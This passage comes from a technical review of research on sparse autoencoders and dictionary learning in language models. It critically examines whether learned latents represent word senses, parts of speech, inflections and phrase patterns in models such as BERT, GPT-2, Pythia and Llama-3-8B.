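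The criterion can also count a pair as a success when a latent does not represent the word's sense. Minegishi and colleagues computed which output tokens the strongest latents promote, to see what each one represents. The results are convincing for the two senses of "space", with "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for one and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" for the other. For "ball" as a dance, the top tokens are "oons", "istics" and "oon", with "park" a little further down. Minegishi and colleagues take "park" as a sign of a social gathering, but these tokens complete "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon" and "ballpark", so the latent appears to concern words that begin with "ball". The pair still counts as a success because the billiard sentence has a different strongest latent.

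As further evidence, they report that the SAE codes for two different senses are farther apart than the hidden states they came from. But sparse codes with thousands of possible latents may be far apart even when the meaning is the same, and this comparison included only pairs with different meanings.

### Latents that ignore the sense

Ait Hou and Hwa instead counted latents that don't distinguish senses. They took ordinary sentences from SemCor, a collection with WordNet senses marked by hand, and read the vectors at the ambiguous word. They call a latent "sense-blind" if its average activation differs between two senses of a word by less than half a standard deviation.

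Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of the active latents were sense-blind in SAEs for GPT-2, and 19% to 36% in SAEs for Pythia-410M. An SAE with 128,000 latents did no better than one with 32,000, which fits the plateau in accuracy on the sentence pairs.

Most active latents therefore show some difference between senses, but a difference of half a standard deviation doesn't mean that a latent is silent for one of them. Some latents may also be sense-blind because, without a template, GPT-2 can use only the words before the target, which in many sentences don't reveal the sense. The influence of word form on neurons fell faster with depth in BERT and ELECTRA, which use context from both directions, than in the left-to-right models. An SAE on BERT might therefore have fewer sense-blind latents, but Ait Hou and Hwa counted them only for GPT-2 and Pythia.

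Ait Hou and Hwa's most striking example is a latent that responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Its automated description mentions intensifying adjectives and adverbs, yet it is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but that seems doubtful, because a latent that is active on nearly half of all inputs can't identify a particular word either. It may track something unrelated to vocabulary, in which case it wouldn't be expected to separate senses.

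None of these tests shows that a model uses the elements that separate senses. The nearest evidence concerns single neurons in GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa picked neurons whose activity differed strongly between two senses of a word, replaced their values with averages, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Replacing the neurons for one group of senses raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with those senses and by only 0.10 on sentences with the others. For the opposite group, the rise was 0.55, which is weaker evidence because replacing the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity on those sentences by 0.64.

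### The importance score

The example of "left" raises a further question about what happens to a factor once a layer has separated the senses. Because Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary for all the layers of BERT, they could follow the same direction from layer to layer. They gave every factor an importance score at each layer, which is the mean of its 1,000 largest activations there:

$$I_j(l) = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{t \in T_j(l)} a_j(t, l).$$

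Here $a_j(t, l)$ is the activation of factor $j$ on token $t$ at layer $l$, and $T_j(l)$ is the set of 1,000 tokens on which that activation is largest.

For factors tied to single words, the score peaked in an early layer and then slowly declined. For factors that respond to longer patterns, it climbed slowly and peaked later, usually after layer 6. Most of the curves were fairly smooth. The same calculation on BERT's original coordinates showed no clear pattern.

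Yun and colleagues inferred that a strong feature from an early layer persists to the final layer, but with gradually decreasing weight because later layers add more features. This is plausible given BERT's skip connections. BERT also rescales the hidden state after every addition, so each new contribution reduces the older ones' share of the total.

But the set $T_j(l)$ is defined separately for each layer, so the 1,000 tokens at layer 2 and the 1,000 at layer 8 need not overlap. If a factor had an activation of 5 on a different set of 1,000 tokens at each of layers 2, 4, 6, and so on, its score would stay at 5 even though no token kept the factor for more than one of these layers. The set does change in practice, since factor 30's top examples included left hands at layer 0 and only departures at layer 4. Persistence would produce a smooth curve, but such a curve doesn't prove that any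 single token keeps the feature.

### One SAE for all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) looked at single tokens. They trained one SAE on the hidden states from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. They note that Yun and colleagues had done much the same with iterative coding. They mainly used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and repeated the work on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their usual SAE was a TopK design that had 64 times as many latents as the hidden state has dimensions and allowed 32 latents to be active at a time.

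Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, for the same reason that Yun and colleagues expected features to persist. Across 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but within a single prompt, many were active at only one. The same latent might also be active at layer 3 for one token and layer 9 for another.

Lawson and colleagues measured this by calculating what share of each latent's total activation on a token fell at each layer. The variance of that distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out. They compared the average variance for single tokens with the variance after pooling all tokens. They summarise the pooled variance as about 100 times larger, but their detailed results put it at 10 to 100 times larger, depending on the model.

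Such a gap arises, for example, when a latent is active only at layer 2 for one token and only at layer 10 for another, with equal strength. The variance across layers is zero for each token, but the distribution pooled over both tokens has a mean of 6 and a variance of 16.

The ratio doesn't require a latent to be active at only one layer per token, though. In a 12-layer model, a latent could be equally active at two neighbouring layers for each token, with the pair varying enough between tokens that the pooled activity is even across all 12 layers. The variance would then be 0.25 for a single token and about 12 for the pool, a ratio of about 2%. With runs of four layers, the ratio would be about 10%. The figures are therefore compatible with latents that stay active for a few layers, but not with latents that typically switch on early and stay on to the end.

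Lawson and colleagues checked two ways the result could be an artefact. An SAE might learn several copies of a latent, each for a different range of layers, so that a feature seems to stop when the next copy has taken over. Many pairs of latents would then have similar directions, but few did. The layers might also use different coordinates for the same information. To allow for this, they applied the "tuned lens", a linear map for each layer that converts its hidden states into the form used at the last layer. Activity on single tokens then spread out somewhat more relative to the pool, but the overall results were similar.

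### Persistent information and short-lived latents

Yun and colleagues took the top tokens separately at each layer and found that factors remained in use over many layers. Lawson and colleagues found the same when they pooled tokens. The two studies disagree about whether this holds for single tokens, which the importance score did not measure.

Information can also persist in a hidden state after a latent has switched off. If a later layer adds several strong new features, an old one can drop out of the 32 that the TopK code keeps, even though it still contributes to the hidden state. The codes in these experiments certainly lost some information, since replacing the Pythia models' hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57. An L1 penalty also suppresses weak features, but it doesn't fix how many can be active, so Yun and colleagues' method may let a fading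 feature stay active for longer.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that much of the information persists across layers. They predicted the hidden states at later layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B from those at earlier layers, using only a matrix multiplication and an added constant. The predictions explained a large share of the variation in the later states, though in Gemma the share was smaller for layers further apart.

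The matrix can turn a direction as well as preserve or shrink it, so information that lies along one direction at layer 6 may lie along another by layer 12, where a different latent responds instead of the original one. The tuned lens should correct for some of this but perhaps not all. Crosscoders, a 2024 method from Jack Lindsey and colleagues, read several layers at once and give each latent a separate direction at each layer, so one latent can follow a feature whose direction changes.

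Differences between the models could also matter, since BERT reads in both directions and combines its layers slightly differently. The Brown corpus test offers a little evidence on single tokens in BERT, because Yun and colleagues measured the same occurrences of "left" at every layer. On average, factor 30 separated the verbs at layer 2, and more clearly at layer 4, so it didn't vanish after one layer. Testing the rest of their claim would require recording the activations of many factors on a fixed set of tokens at every layer, then applying Lawson and colleagues' variance measure to the original BERT dictionary.

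## Parts of speech and inflection

Factor 30 separated the verb "left" from other uses of the word, but most claims about grammar cover the whole vocabulary. The weakest is that a program can identify a word's part of speech from its sparse code, using as many dictionary elements as it needs. A much stronger claim is that a single element represents a word class, for example by being active on nouns and little else. Researchers have also reported elements for inflections, such as the superlative or the past tense, that are active regardless of what the words mean.

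A program could identify words' parts of speech from their factors even if the stronger claims were false. Zhang and colleagues' "fruit" and "vehicle" factors, for instance, respond mostly to nouns. A program that has learned this can classify "plums" and "taxis" as nouns, and with enough such factors it could tag most of the vocabulary without a factor for nouns in general.

### Grammar among the discourse atoms

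Arora and colleagues were looking for topics, and grammar mostly interfered. They suspected that it accounted for the 100 or so atoms they discarded as meaningless. In their model of text, words occur together because they fit the same topic, but "of" and "the" occur together whatever the topic is. They thought the meaningless atoms acted as smoothing terms that absorb such patterns. One of their two grounds for discarding an atom was that it appeared in the representations of a very large number of words. An atom for nouns would also meet that criterion, so some of the discarded atoms may have been grammatical, though Arora and colleagues don't report checking this.

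Some of the retained atoms combine a topic with a grammatical form. The nine words closest to one atom are all "-ing" forms, mostly for things people do with their hands, such as "slapping", "squeezing", "twisting" and "grabbing". Another atom has eight plural nouns for events, such as "seminars" and "concerts", along with the verb "organizes". But an atom for violent death includes "drowning", "suicides", "murder" and "commits", so the atoms don't consistently group words by form. For the lineup test of word senses, the program pooled each word's atoms with those of its inflected forms, effectively ignoring inflection.

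### Tagging with 1,024 sparse features

Berend (2016) ran an early test of whether sparse codes contain parts of speech in *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling*, using treebanks (collections of text with the grammar marked) in 12 languages. For each language, Berend took pretrained static 64-dimensional word vectors and learned a dictionary of 1,024 elements. Each word's features were its active elements and the sign, but not the size, of each activation. A standard tagger, which looks for the most probable sequence of tags for a sentence, received these features for each word and its neighbour on either side, but not the words themselves or their spelling.

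| Features given to the tagger | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Words, word combinations and spelling | 95.75 |
| Sparse codes | 94.44 |
| Brown clusters | 93.27 |
| Original dense vectors | 91.17 |
| Words and word combinations | 90.77 |

Brown clustering, an older method, sorts words into a hierarchy of groups by their contexts. Each word belongs to only one group at each level.

The sparse codes beat the dense vectors by 3.3 points. They can't add to the information in a word's dense vector, but they make it easier for a simple tagger to use. The tagger adds up one weight per feature, so 1,024 on-off features let it give separate weights to many small groups of words. With the dense vector's 64 numbers, it can only make a tag more or less likely as each number grows. Brown clusters, which also group words, came within 1.2 points of the sparse codes. Much of the gain therefore probably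 comes from grouping words, rather than from directions that match grammatical categories.

Sparse codes had the largest advantage over plain words when training text was scarce. For English, with almost 40,000 training sentences, the tagger scored 97.20% with sparse codes and 96.99% with words and their combinations. When Berend cut the training text to 150 sentences per language, the averages across languages were 84.83% with sparse codes and 70.28% with words and their combinations. A tagger can use what it learned from "pears" to tag "plums" if the sparse codes of the two words share an element. This works only for words that have a suitable vector. For two Ancient Greek treebanks, Berend had to use vectors from Modern Greek, which covered less than half of the text, and the sparse codes scored 14 and 24 points below a tagger that used only word identity.

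Accuracy stayed almost the same over a wide range of penalties and fell only when more than 99.5% of the activations were zero. At 99.5%, about five elements per word are active, the number that Arora and colleagues allowed. Vectors trained on windows of two words around each word tended to give better tags than vectors trained on windows of ten, presumably because a word's immediate neighbours depend more on its grammar, while the words in a wider window depend more on the topic.

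Berend's results are strong evidence that sparse codes of static vectors contain part-of-speech information that a simple program can use. The tagger also used the neighbouring words and the order of the tags, so its score of 94.44% doesn't measure what one word's code contains. Berend doesn't report which elements of the codes mattered for which tags.

### "Superlative", "comparative" and "past tense"

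Zhang and colleagues made the stronger claim that particular factors stand for particular inflections. Their best case is the "superlative" factor in GloVe vectors. They named it from a printed list of 70 words, all of them superlatives, including the irregular "best", "worst" and "most". GloVe treats each word as a unit, without using its letters, so the factor can't be detecting the ending "-est". In their plot of selected words and their superlatives, the factor had much larger activations on the superlatives. It is less clear how many of all superlatives the factor captures, because the list lacks common ones such as "latest", "lowest" and "least", which may have smaller activations or none.

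Other grammatical labels fit less well. Zhang and colleagues found a "comparative" factor in the vector for "big". They offer "big" as an example of a word that combines meaning with grammar, but "big" isn't a comparative. The factor may respond to any adjective that people often use in comparisons, in which case its name is too narrow.

The "present tense" factor has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues noticed that "sing" had an abnormally high activation on it in vectors from fastText, a program that builds each word's vector partly from short sequences of letters. They attributed this to the letters "ing", which "sing" shares with words like "running" and "eating". But "sing" is a present-tense form, as in "they sing", so a high activation would be correct if the factor represented the present tense. It looks like a mistake only if the factor responds to "-ing" forms, which English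 also uses for the past, as in "she was singing".

The clearest evidence for the past tense comes from a group of factors. Zhang and colleagues plotted the group's activations over many words and found that several factors were active on the same words. The vector for "won" contains "past tense" alongside "match", "award" and "sports", so the code separates the tense from the meaning of the verb, though it doesn't assign the tense to a single factor.

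Zhang and colleagues also added factors to word vectors. When they added four times the "superlative" factor to "good", the nearest word to the result was "best". They chose four because the word vectors have an average length of 7.2 and the factors a length of 1, so adding a factor only once would have changed little. The result is impressive because "best" shares no stem with "good", but the two vectors were probably close to begin with. A fuller test would add the factor to a few hundred adjectives, count how often the nearest word is the right superlative, and compare that count with the results of adding other vectors of the same length.

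In one of their results, adding the "negative prefix" factor to "unwise" gave "prudent", which one would expect from removing the factor instead. The sign may be a misprint. Other results involve derivation rather than inflection, such as "Italy" plus "national" giving "Italian", or "dancers" minus "profession" giving "dance".

A larger test of the factors used analogy questions. To complete "bad is to worse as cheap is to ...", the usual method computes "worse" minus "bad" plus "cheap" and looks for the nearest word. It often finds the right meaning in the wrong form, in this case "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". Zhang and colleagues required the answer to have a higher activation on the relevant group of factors than the words in the other category, here the plain adjectives. With GloVe vectors, this raised the score on grammatical analogies from 72.6% to 79.8%.

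Zhang and colleagues number the tasks instead of naming them, so the names here assume that they kept the test's usual order. Past-tense questions had the second-largest gain in percentage points, behind another verb task, rising from 64.1% to 83.7%. Superlatives rose from 92.2% to 95.6%, while plural nouns fell from 96.0% to 91.4%. They attribute the few losses to clustering that failed to group the right factors. The improvements support the idea that the factors carry information about inflection. But the condition also gives the program the relation being tested, which plain vector arithmetic has to infer from one pair of words, so the comparison isn't quite fair. And because the method relies on groups of factors, it can't show that any single factor stands for an inflection.

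### Factor 99

Yun and colleagues labelled one of their BERT factors, number 99, "past tense". Their appendix gives 15 example passages for it at layer 10, and all of them contain a past-tense verb, but they have much more in common than that. In six, a publication "ranked" something, as *Rolling Stone* did with John Lennon's "Imagine". In five more, a critic, publication or ratings board rated, listed, described, noted or considered something. The last four are about a company releasing a single or a series of comics.

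If factor 99 were for the past tense, its strongest examples in an encyclopaedia should include verbs such as "marched" and "flooded", which are common there, but none of the examples has such a verb. Encyclopaedias narrate mostly in the past tense, so a factor for almost any kind of event would also have past-tense examples. In the appendix, most examples for factor 42, which Yun and colleagues labelled "something unfortunate happened", are also in the past tense, with verbs such as "suffered" and "died".

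A label like "a publication or company ranks, reviews or releases a work" would fit factor 99 better. Two invented sentences could test whether the factor responds to subject matter or tense. "*Rolling Stone* ranks the song third" has the same subject matter in a different tense, and "The farmer opened the gate" has the same tense but is about something else. Yun and colleagues ran this kind of test on a factor for runs of adjectives, but report no such test for factor 99. Factor 99 is also missing from their table of how many of a factor's top 200 examples fit its label.

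Factor 51, labelled as the possessive "'s", raises the same doubt. Of its 15 top examples, 13 concern a book, album, song, film or game, as in "the album's production", though several are near-duplicates. These examples don't show whether the factor responds to possessives in general and is most active in articles about creative works, or responds only to possessives that refer back to such a work.

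### Seventeen word classes in Llama-3-8B

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough later test of word class in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They ran Llama-3-8B, a GPT-style model from Meta, on the GUM treebank, about 250,000 tokens of English from news, blogs, academic writing and other genres. Each token has one of 17 tags from Universal Dependencies, a scheme for marking grammar the same way across languages. A public SAE with 131,072 latents turned the hidden states at layer 30, close to the output, into sparse codes.

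For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues trained a yes-or-no classifier on the codes and ranked the latents by how strongly they counted in favour of the tag. They then selected latents from the top of the ranking until 95% of the tokens with that tag activated at least one of them. The ratios they report imply that this took 4 latents for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", 11 for determiners such as "the", 34 for nouns, 52 for verbs and 81 for adjectives. The groups selected for all 17 tags contained 498 distinct latents, 12% of which belonged to more than one group.

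A classifier that used only the 498 latents tagged 89% of tokens correctly, about the same as one that used the full code. So the code represents word classes fairly compactly, which is consistent with Berend's findings for static vectors.

The groups are much less selective than this suggests. To measure the overlap, Bondielli and colleagues defined a distinctiveness score for each tag $c$,

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}},$$

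where $M_{c,c'}$ is the share of tokens tagged $c$ on which at least one latent from the group for $c'$ is active. The score is 1 if only the right group is ever active, and about 0.06 if all 17 groups are equally active. The mean was 0.27. For nouns it was 0.34, which means that a typical noun activated the noun group and nearly two others. For interjections it was 0.09, which works out at about nine wrong groups per token.

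Bondielli and colleagues found that several latents from the pronoun group were active on "I" in sentences that began with "I saw". When they put "1." at the front of the sentence, the activations moved to the "1". The latents had been responding to the first token, whatever it was. Across all their test sentences, counting each active latent as a prediction of its tag found 94% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the predictions were right.

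Bondielli and colleagues conclude that latents and word classes don't match one to one. This is probably right for nouns and adjectives, but their evidence allows for exceptions. The classifiers for determiners, coordinating conjunctions, pronouns and punctuation each had one latent with by far the largest weight. Among open classes, which readily take in new words, only verbs had a clearly dominant latent. A large weight doesn't establish a match, since a latent with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The most direct test would be the precision and recall of each of these latents on its own, which Bondielli and colleagues don't report.

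Even latents that closely match a part of speech might not represent it as a category. English has few determiners, so a handful of latents for individual words such as "the", "a" and "this" could cover nearly all of them without representing what they have in common. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that small groups go with small, stable vocabularies, and advise against treating group size as a measure of abstraction.

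The choice of token may also have made the open classes look more scattered than they are. When the model splits a word into pieces, Bondielli and colleagues use the code for the first piece, because they reason that the word's identity first becomes available there. But if a model splits "balloons" into "ball" and "oons", the hidden state at "ball" can't reflect the ending, and endings such as "-ness" and "-ly" are among the best clues to word class in English. Nouns, verbs and adjectives tend to be longer and rarer than determiners, so splitting should affect them more.

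### What the input embeddings already contain

Bondielli and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's vectors without an SAE. Macro-F1 in the table averages the F1 scores of the individual tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Data for the classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Full SAE code at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
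| Input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE code, with a random tag for each word form | 0.54 | 0.42 |

(The running text gives 0.97 as the macro-F1 for the SAE code, but the table's 0.78 fits the gap of 34 to 37 points that they report between the real and random tags.)

A classifier that used input embeddings did as well as one that used the SAE code from layer 30, where the model has had 30 layers to take account of context. An input embedding is the same in every sentence, so the first classifier has to give "left" the same tag every time. But most English words nearly always belong to one class, so a program can tag most tokens correctly without looking at the rest of the sentence.

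To test whether the classifier had simply memorised words, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word form a random tag and retrained the classifier. If it had only been matching words to tags, it should have learned the random tags just as well, but its accuracy dropped by 34 points. They conclude that lexical identity plays a minor role.

That conclusion goes too far, because a classifier can infer a word's class from its vector without either memorising the word or using the sentence. The embeddings of "fluffy" and "furry" are probably similar, so a classifier that has learned the tag of one can guess the tag of the other. When the control assigns tags at random, similar words no longer tend to share a tag, and this kind of guess fails. The control is therefore evidence against rote memorisation and shows that the classifier relies on something words of the same class share, but that information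 could come entirely from the words themselves rather than from the sentence.

The raw hidden states at layer 30 scored four points higher than the embeddings, probably because they include context. The SAE code shows no such gain in overall accuracy. It might still handle ambiguous words better than the embeddings but lose that gain through other mistakes, for instance on rare words that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Scoring only the words that occur with more than one tag would show whether this is so. The test of factor 30 did this for a single word, where the sparse code clearly used context.

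Context may affect how the groups are organised. Bondielli and colleagues repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15. The number of latents needed changed little, from 530 at layer 2 to 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30, and accuracy stayed at 0.87 or 0.88. But mean distinctiveness rose from 0.15 at layer 2 to 0.32 at layer 15, then fell to 0.27 at layer 30, and the group for prepositions shrank from 71 latents to 16. The middle layers may separate the classes more cleanly, even though a classifier can already recover most tags near the input.

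### Number, gender and tense across languages

For inflection, the best later evidence comes from multilingual models. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They also trained probes on text in those languages to detect values such as plural number, feminine gender or past tense. Each probe took the sum of the hidden states in a sentence, so it had to detect whether the sentence contained a plural, for example, but not which word was plural.

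Brinkmann and colleagues estimated how much each latent influenced each probe and kept the top 32 for every combination of language and category. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50% (shared latents divided by all latents in either list), which means they shared about 21 of their 32 latents. One latent was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have it.

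Since these grammatical latents are shared across languages, they can't simply be detecting a particular word or ending. A latent for the English word "walked" or the ending "-ed" would not detect the past tense in Turkish. Heap and colleagues showed that untrained networks can also produce latents tied to single word forms, but it is hard to see how they could produce one that responds to the past tense in several unrelated languages.

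The shared latents also affected the probes' performance. Removing all latents that appeared in the lists of at least two languages lowered it on Llama to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so the probes depend mostly on a fairly small set of latents. The model itself may or may not use these latents, since Brinkmann and colleagues selected them for their effect on the probes.

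They tested the model's behaviour with translation. For each category, they picked one latent whose activations were easy to interpret and set it to a multiple of its highest normal value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They then gave the translation back to the model, without any intervention, and checked whether the probe's prediction had changed. Changing one latent often turned a present tense into a past or a singular into a plural, and rarely changed the other categories, but for some categories one latent often wasn't enough.

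These interventions are stronger evidence than Zhang and colleagues' vector arithmetic because they changed what a model wrote, not just which word embedding was closest. However, Brinkmann and colleagues had to set activations well outside the normal range and tune them separately for each language and category, and some settings made the model produce nonsense. Pushing a latent that far can make a model write in the past tense even if the latent's ordinary activations have little to do with tense. Some latents that strongly affected a probe also had little effect on the translation.

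The latents don't always correspond to single categories, either. On average, the sets for two different values shared 13.9% of their latents, but those for singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Languages often mark the two together, as French does in "il", so a latent may represent the combination. A model may also represent the two values of one category differently. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that editing latents for the plural changed a model's choice of verb more effectively than editing latents for the singular, which suggests that the model represents the singular partly as the absence of a plural.

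### Why a superlative may be easier to isolate than a noun

So far, the evidence for single elements is better for inflection than for word class. The way sparse coding works offers a plausible reason. Suppose the vector for "plum" is the sum of a "fruit" direction and a "noun" direction, which are orthogonal unit vectors. A dictionary with both directions needs two activations of 1 to rebuild the vector, so an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation comes to $2\lambda$. A dictionary with a single "fruit noun" direction halfway between the two needs only one activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to $1.41\lambda$.

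Almost all words for fruit are nouns, so a single dictionary element can combine the fruit and noun directions. The same is true of words for vehicles and crockery. Topic elements can therefore absorb the noun direction across the whole vocabulary. A separate noun element would also be active often, since about one token in six in GUM is a noun, and sparse coding penalizes every activation.

The superlative is different because it occurs in words that have little in common apart from their form, such as "strongest", "funniest" and "wettest". A combined direction for "strong" and the superlative would be useful for little more than the word "strongest", and a dictionary of 1,000 elements is too small to include such a direction for every adjective. Using one superlative direction for all of them takes fewer elements.

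If this explanation is correct, larger dictionaries should isolate inflections less cleanly, because they have room for combinations. The past tense might split into past-tense verbs of reporting, of movement and so on. Factor 99 looks like such a combination, and so does Arora and colleagues' atom for "slapping" and "squeezing". The argument applies to TopK SAEs as well as to those with an L1 penalty, since a combined latent in a TopK SAE takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

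But the comparison between inflection and word class also depends on the tests, which differed between the studies. Bondielli and colleagues counted how many latents it took to cover a word class and how often those latents were active on other words. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for influential latents and picked the most interpretable one for each intervention. Tense might look as scattered as nouns do on Bondielli's test, since the probes for inflection also drew on a long tail of latents with small effects, and someone using Brinkmann's method might find a latent that turns nouns into verbs. Universal Dependencies marks tense, number and degree as well as word class, so researchers could run the same tests on both kinds of latents, using the same text.

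## Phrase and clause patterns

Word class and inflection are properties of single words, but Yun and colleagues also reported factors for arrangements of several words. They called these factors "mid-level" because their importance scores peaked in later layers than those of single-word factors.

A phrase pattern has open places for different words, so "dry, sandy and acidic" and "charming, audacious and timely" follow the same pattern, though they share only the word "and". A constituent is a group of words that grammar treats as a unit, such as "the old cabinet", which "it" can replace. Patterns often include only part of a constituent. For example, "The historian Nora Berend says that" follows a pattern common in encyclopaedias, but it consists of a subject, a verb and only the first word of the next clause. A fixed string, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", has no open places. A topic doesn't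 depend on how words are arranged, since a passage about a shipwreck can use any construction.

These distinctions suggest a way to test a factor's label. A factor that represents a pattern should stay active when the words change but their arrangement doesn't, and one that represents a topic should stay active when the arrangement changes but the subject matter doesn't.

### Seventeen mid-level factors

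Yun and colleagues print examples for 17 mid-level factors. The table sorts the factors by what their examples have in common, which doesn't always match the label.

| Kind | Factors, with Yun and colleagues' labels shortened |
|---|---|
| Grammatical arrangement | Consecutive adjectives (35), listed nouns (195), relative clauses (25), "transition sentence" (134) |
| Partly grammatical | Possessive "'s" (51), name and career in a paraphrase (125) |
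| Writing convention | Unit conversion (13), season names (86), institution with abbreviation (184), time span in years (193), "city, state" (225) |
| Topic or type of name | Misfortune (42), doing something again (50), African names (102), male names (24), "in some locations" (152), "past tense" (99) |

Four of the 17 factors are clearly syntactic, or six on a generous count. Factor 125 is borderline because its examples share both a grammatical frame (an occupation or employer, a name and a verb of reporting) and a topic (scholars, critics or journalists giving an opinion). Yun and colleagues chose which factors to print, so these proportions can't be extended to the whole dictionary.

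Factor 134 is labeled "Transition sentence", a vague name for a specific pattern, clause coordination. In 14 of its 15 examples, a second full clause follows the first after "but", "and" or a semicolon, as in "but NBC later announced it would be expanded".

The label for factor 25 is less secure. Yun and colleagues call it "attributive clauses", another term for relative clauses, and 10 of its 15 examples contain one, such as "Argentina, which ranks 17th". The other five don't, including one that describes a heptathlon as "consisting of seven events" and a decathlon as consisting of ten. But all 15 seem to come from passages that describe parallel items in turn, such as two motorway exits and the roads they serve, or the median incomes of men and women. Relative clauses are a common way to attach a description to each item, so the factor may respond to parallel descriptions rather than relative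 clauses. Testing it on a sentence like "The man who called yesterday has left", which has a relative clause but no parallel items, would help to decide.

The label "in some locations", for factor 152, fits its examples worst. Six of the 15 examples mention no relevant location, including one about a racehorse (printed twice) and one about the chemistry of actinides. Many of the 15 contain "also", "both", "each" or "for instance", so the factor might respond to sentences that add a further example to a general statement.

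### Top examples by layer

For ten of these factors, Yun and colleagues took the 200 largest activations at each of four layers and counted how many of the passages fit the label.

| Pattern | Layer 4 (%) | Layer 6 (%) | Layer 8 (%) | Layer 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Name and career in a paraphrase | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Unit conversion | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
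| Season names | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| Institution with abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| "City, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |
| Time span in years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| Misfortune | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Doing something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The topics and names at the bottom already fit well at layer 4, while most of the arrangements and conventions need more layers. This makes sense, because recognising a list takes several words, while "suffered" alone can signal misfortune. Time spans are an exception, perhaps because two years joined by a dash are easy to recognise. Season names look almost the same ("2005–06"), yet none of the top examples fit that label at layer 4 and all of them did at layer 6. By then there is presumably enough context to distinguish a football season from the years of a war.

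Before layer 8, the printed examples for factor 13 show patterns other than unit conversion. At layer 4, they have a single number in brackets, such as a footballer's goal tally or a journal's issue number. At layer 6, they have an actor's name in brackets after the character's, as in "Willy Wonka (Johnny Depp)". Yun and colleagues explain that parts of the final pattern, such as brackets and numbers, activate the factor in earlier layers. But the layer 6 examples have no numbers in their brackets. As in "56 inches (140 cm)", their brackets contain a counterpart to whatever comes before them. Even at layer 10, one of the 15 printed examples is "Lynette Federer (born Durand)". The factor may represent bracketed counterparts in general, with conversions the most common kind in Wikipedia.

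The percentages measure precision only among the largest activations, and they don't measure recall. Yun and colleagues don't say who judged the examples, or how often random passages would fit the same labels, which matters for a pattern as common as a list. The 200 examples may also not be independent. Six of the 15 printed for "African names" mention the same man, Mwanga, apparently in a single article about a jazz album. The table includes only one of the four clearly syntactic factors, the one for listed nouns.

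### Adjectives in a row, or the tone of a review?

Yun and colleagues also edited sentences to see how the activation of factor 35 changed at layer 8. They started from one of the factor's top-activating examples, in which a critic calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives ("delightful, lively, exciting, interesting") | 9.2 |
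| Negative adjectives ("unfortunate, heartbroken, annoying, boring") | 8.2 |
| New sentence calling a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| Shortened to "thrilling and sometimes downright silly songs" | 7.8 |
| Neutral words ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Three of the adjectives masked, leaving "thrilling" | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence about balloons in a game | 0.0 |

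Yun and colleagues conclude that the factor's activation rises as a sentence gets closer to the pattern of consecutive adjectives. The first few results agree with this. Replacing the adjectives hardly changes the activation, so the factor isn't tied to particular words. Negative adjectives activate it nearly as strongly as positive ones, so it doesn't simply track praise.

Two of the other results fit that conclusion less well. The shortened sentence has lost most of its run of adjectives but still scores 7.8, while the sentence with neutral words keeps a run of the original length and scores only 6.2. If the factor mainly tracked adjectives in sequence, the neutral sentence should score higher. The factor seems to respond more to whether the words are evaluative. The masked sentence also suggests this, since it keeps more than half of the original activation with only "thrilling" left from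 the run.

The neutral sentence is an imperfect test, however. "Rock" is usually a noun, so it interrupts the run of adjectives. It also replaces "thrilling", and Yun and colleagues may well have read the activation at that word, since both the masked and shortened sentences keep it. A list such as "natural, smooth, soft, electronic" might have scored higher.

All the sentences with an activation above zero describe an album or a book, and most of the factor's printed top examples also come from reviews. The one sentence on another subject has no run of adjectives, so it can't show whether the factor responds to the adjectives or the subject. Two further sentences would test these separately. "The soil is dry, sandy, acidic and thin" lists adjectives outside a review, and "The *Times* called the album a triumph" evaluates an album without listing adjectives. On the evidence so far, "evaluative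 description, especially in a series" is a better label than "consecutive adjectives". The pattern is still partly grammatical, but it also depends on subject matter, much as factor 125 does.

### Tokens in context

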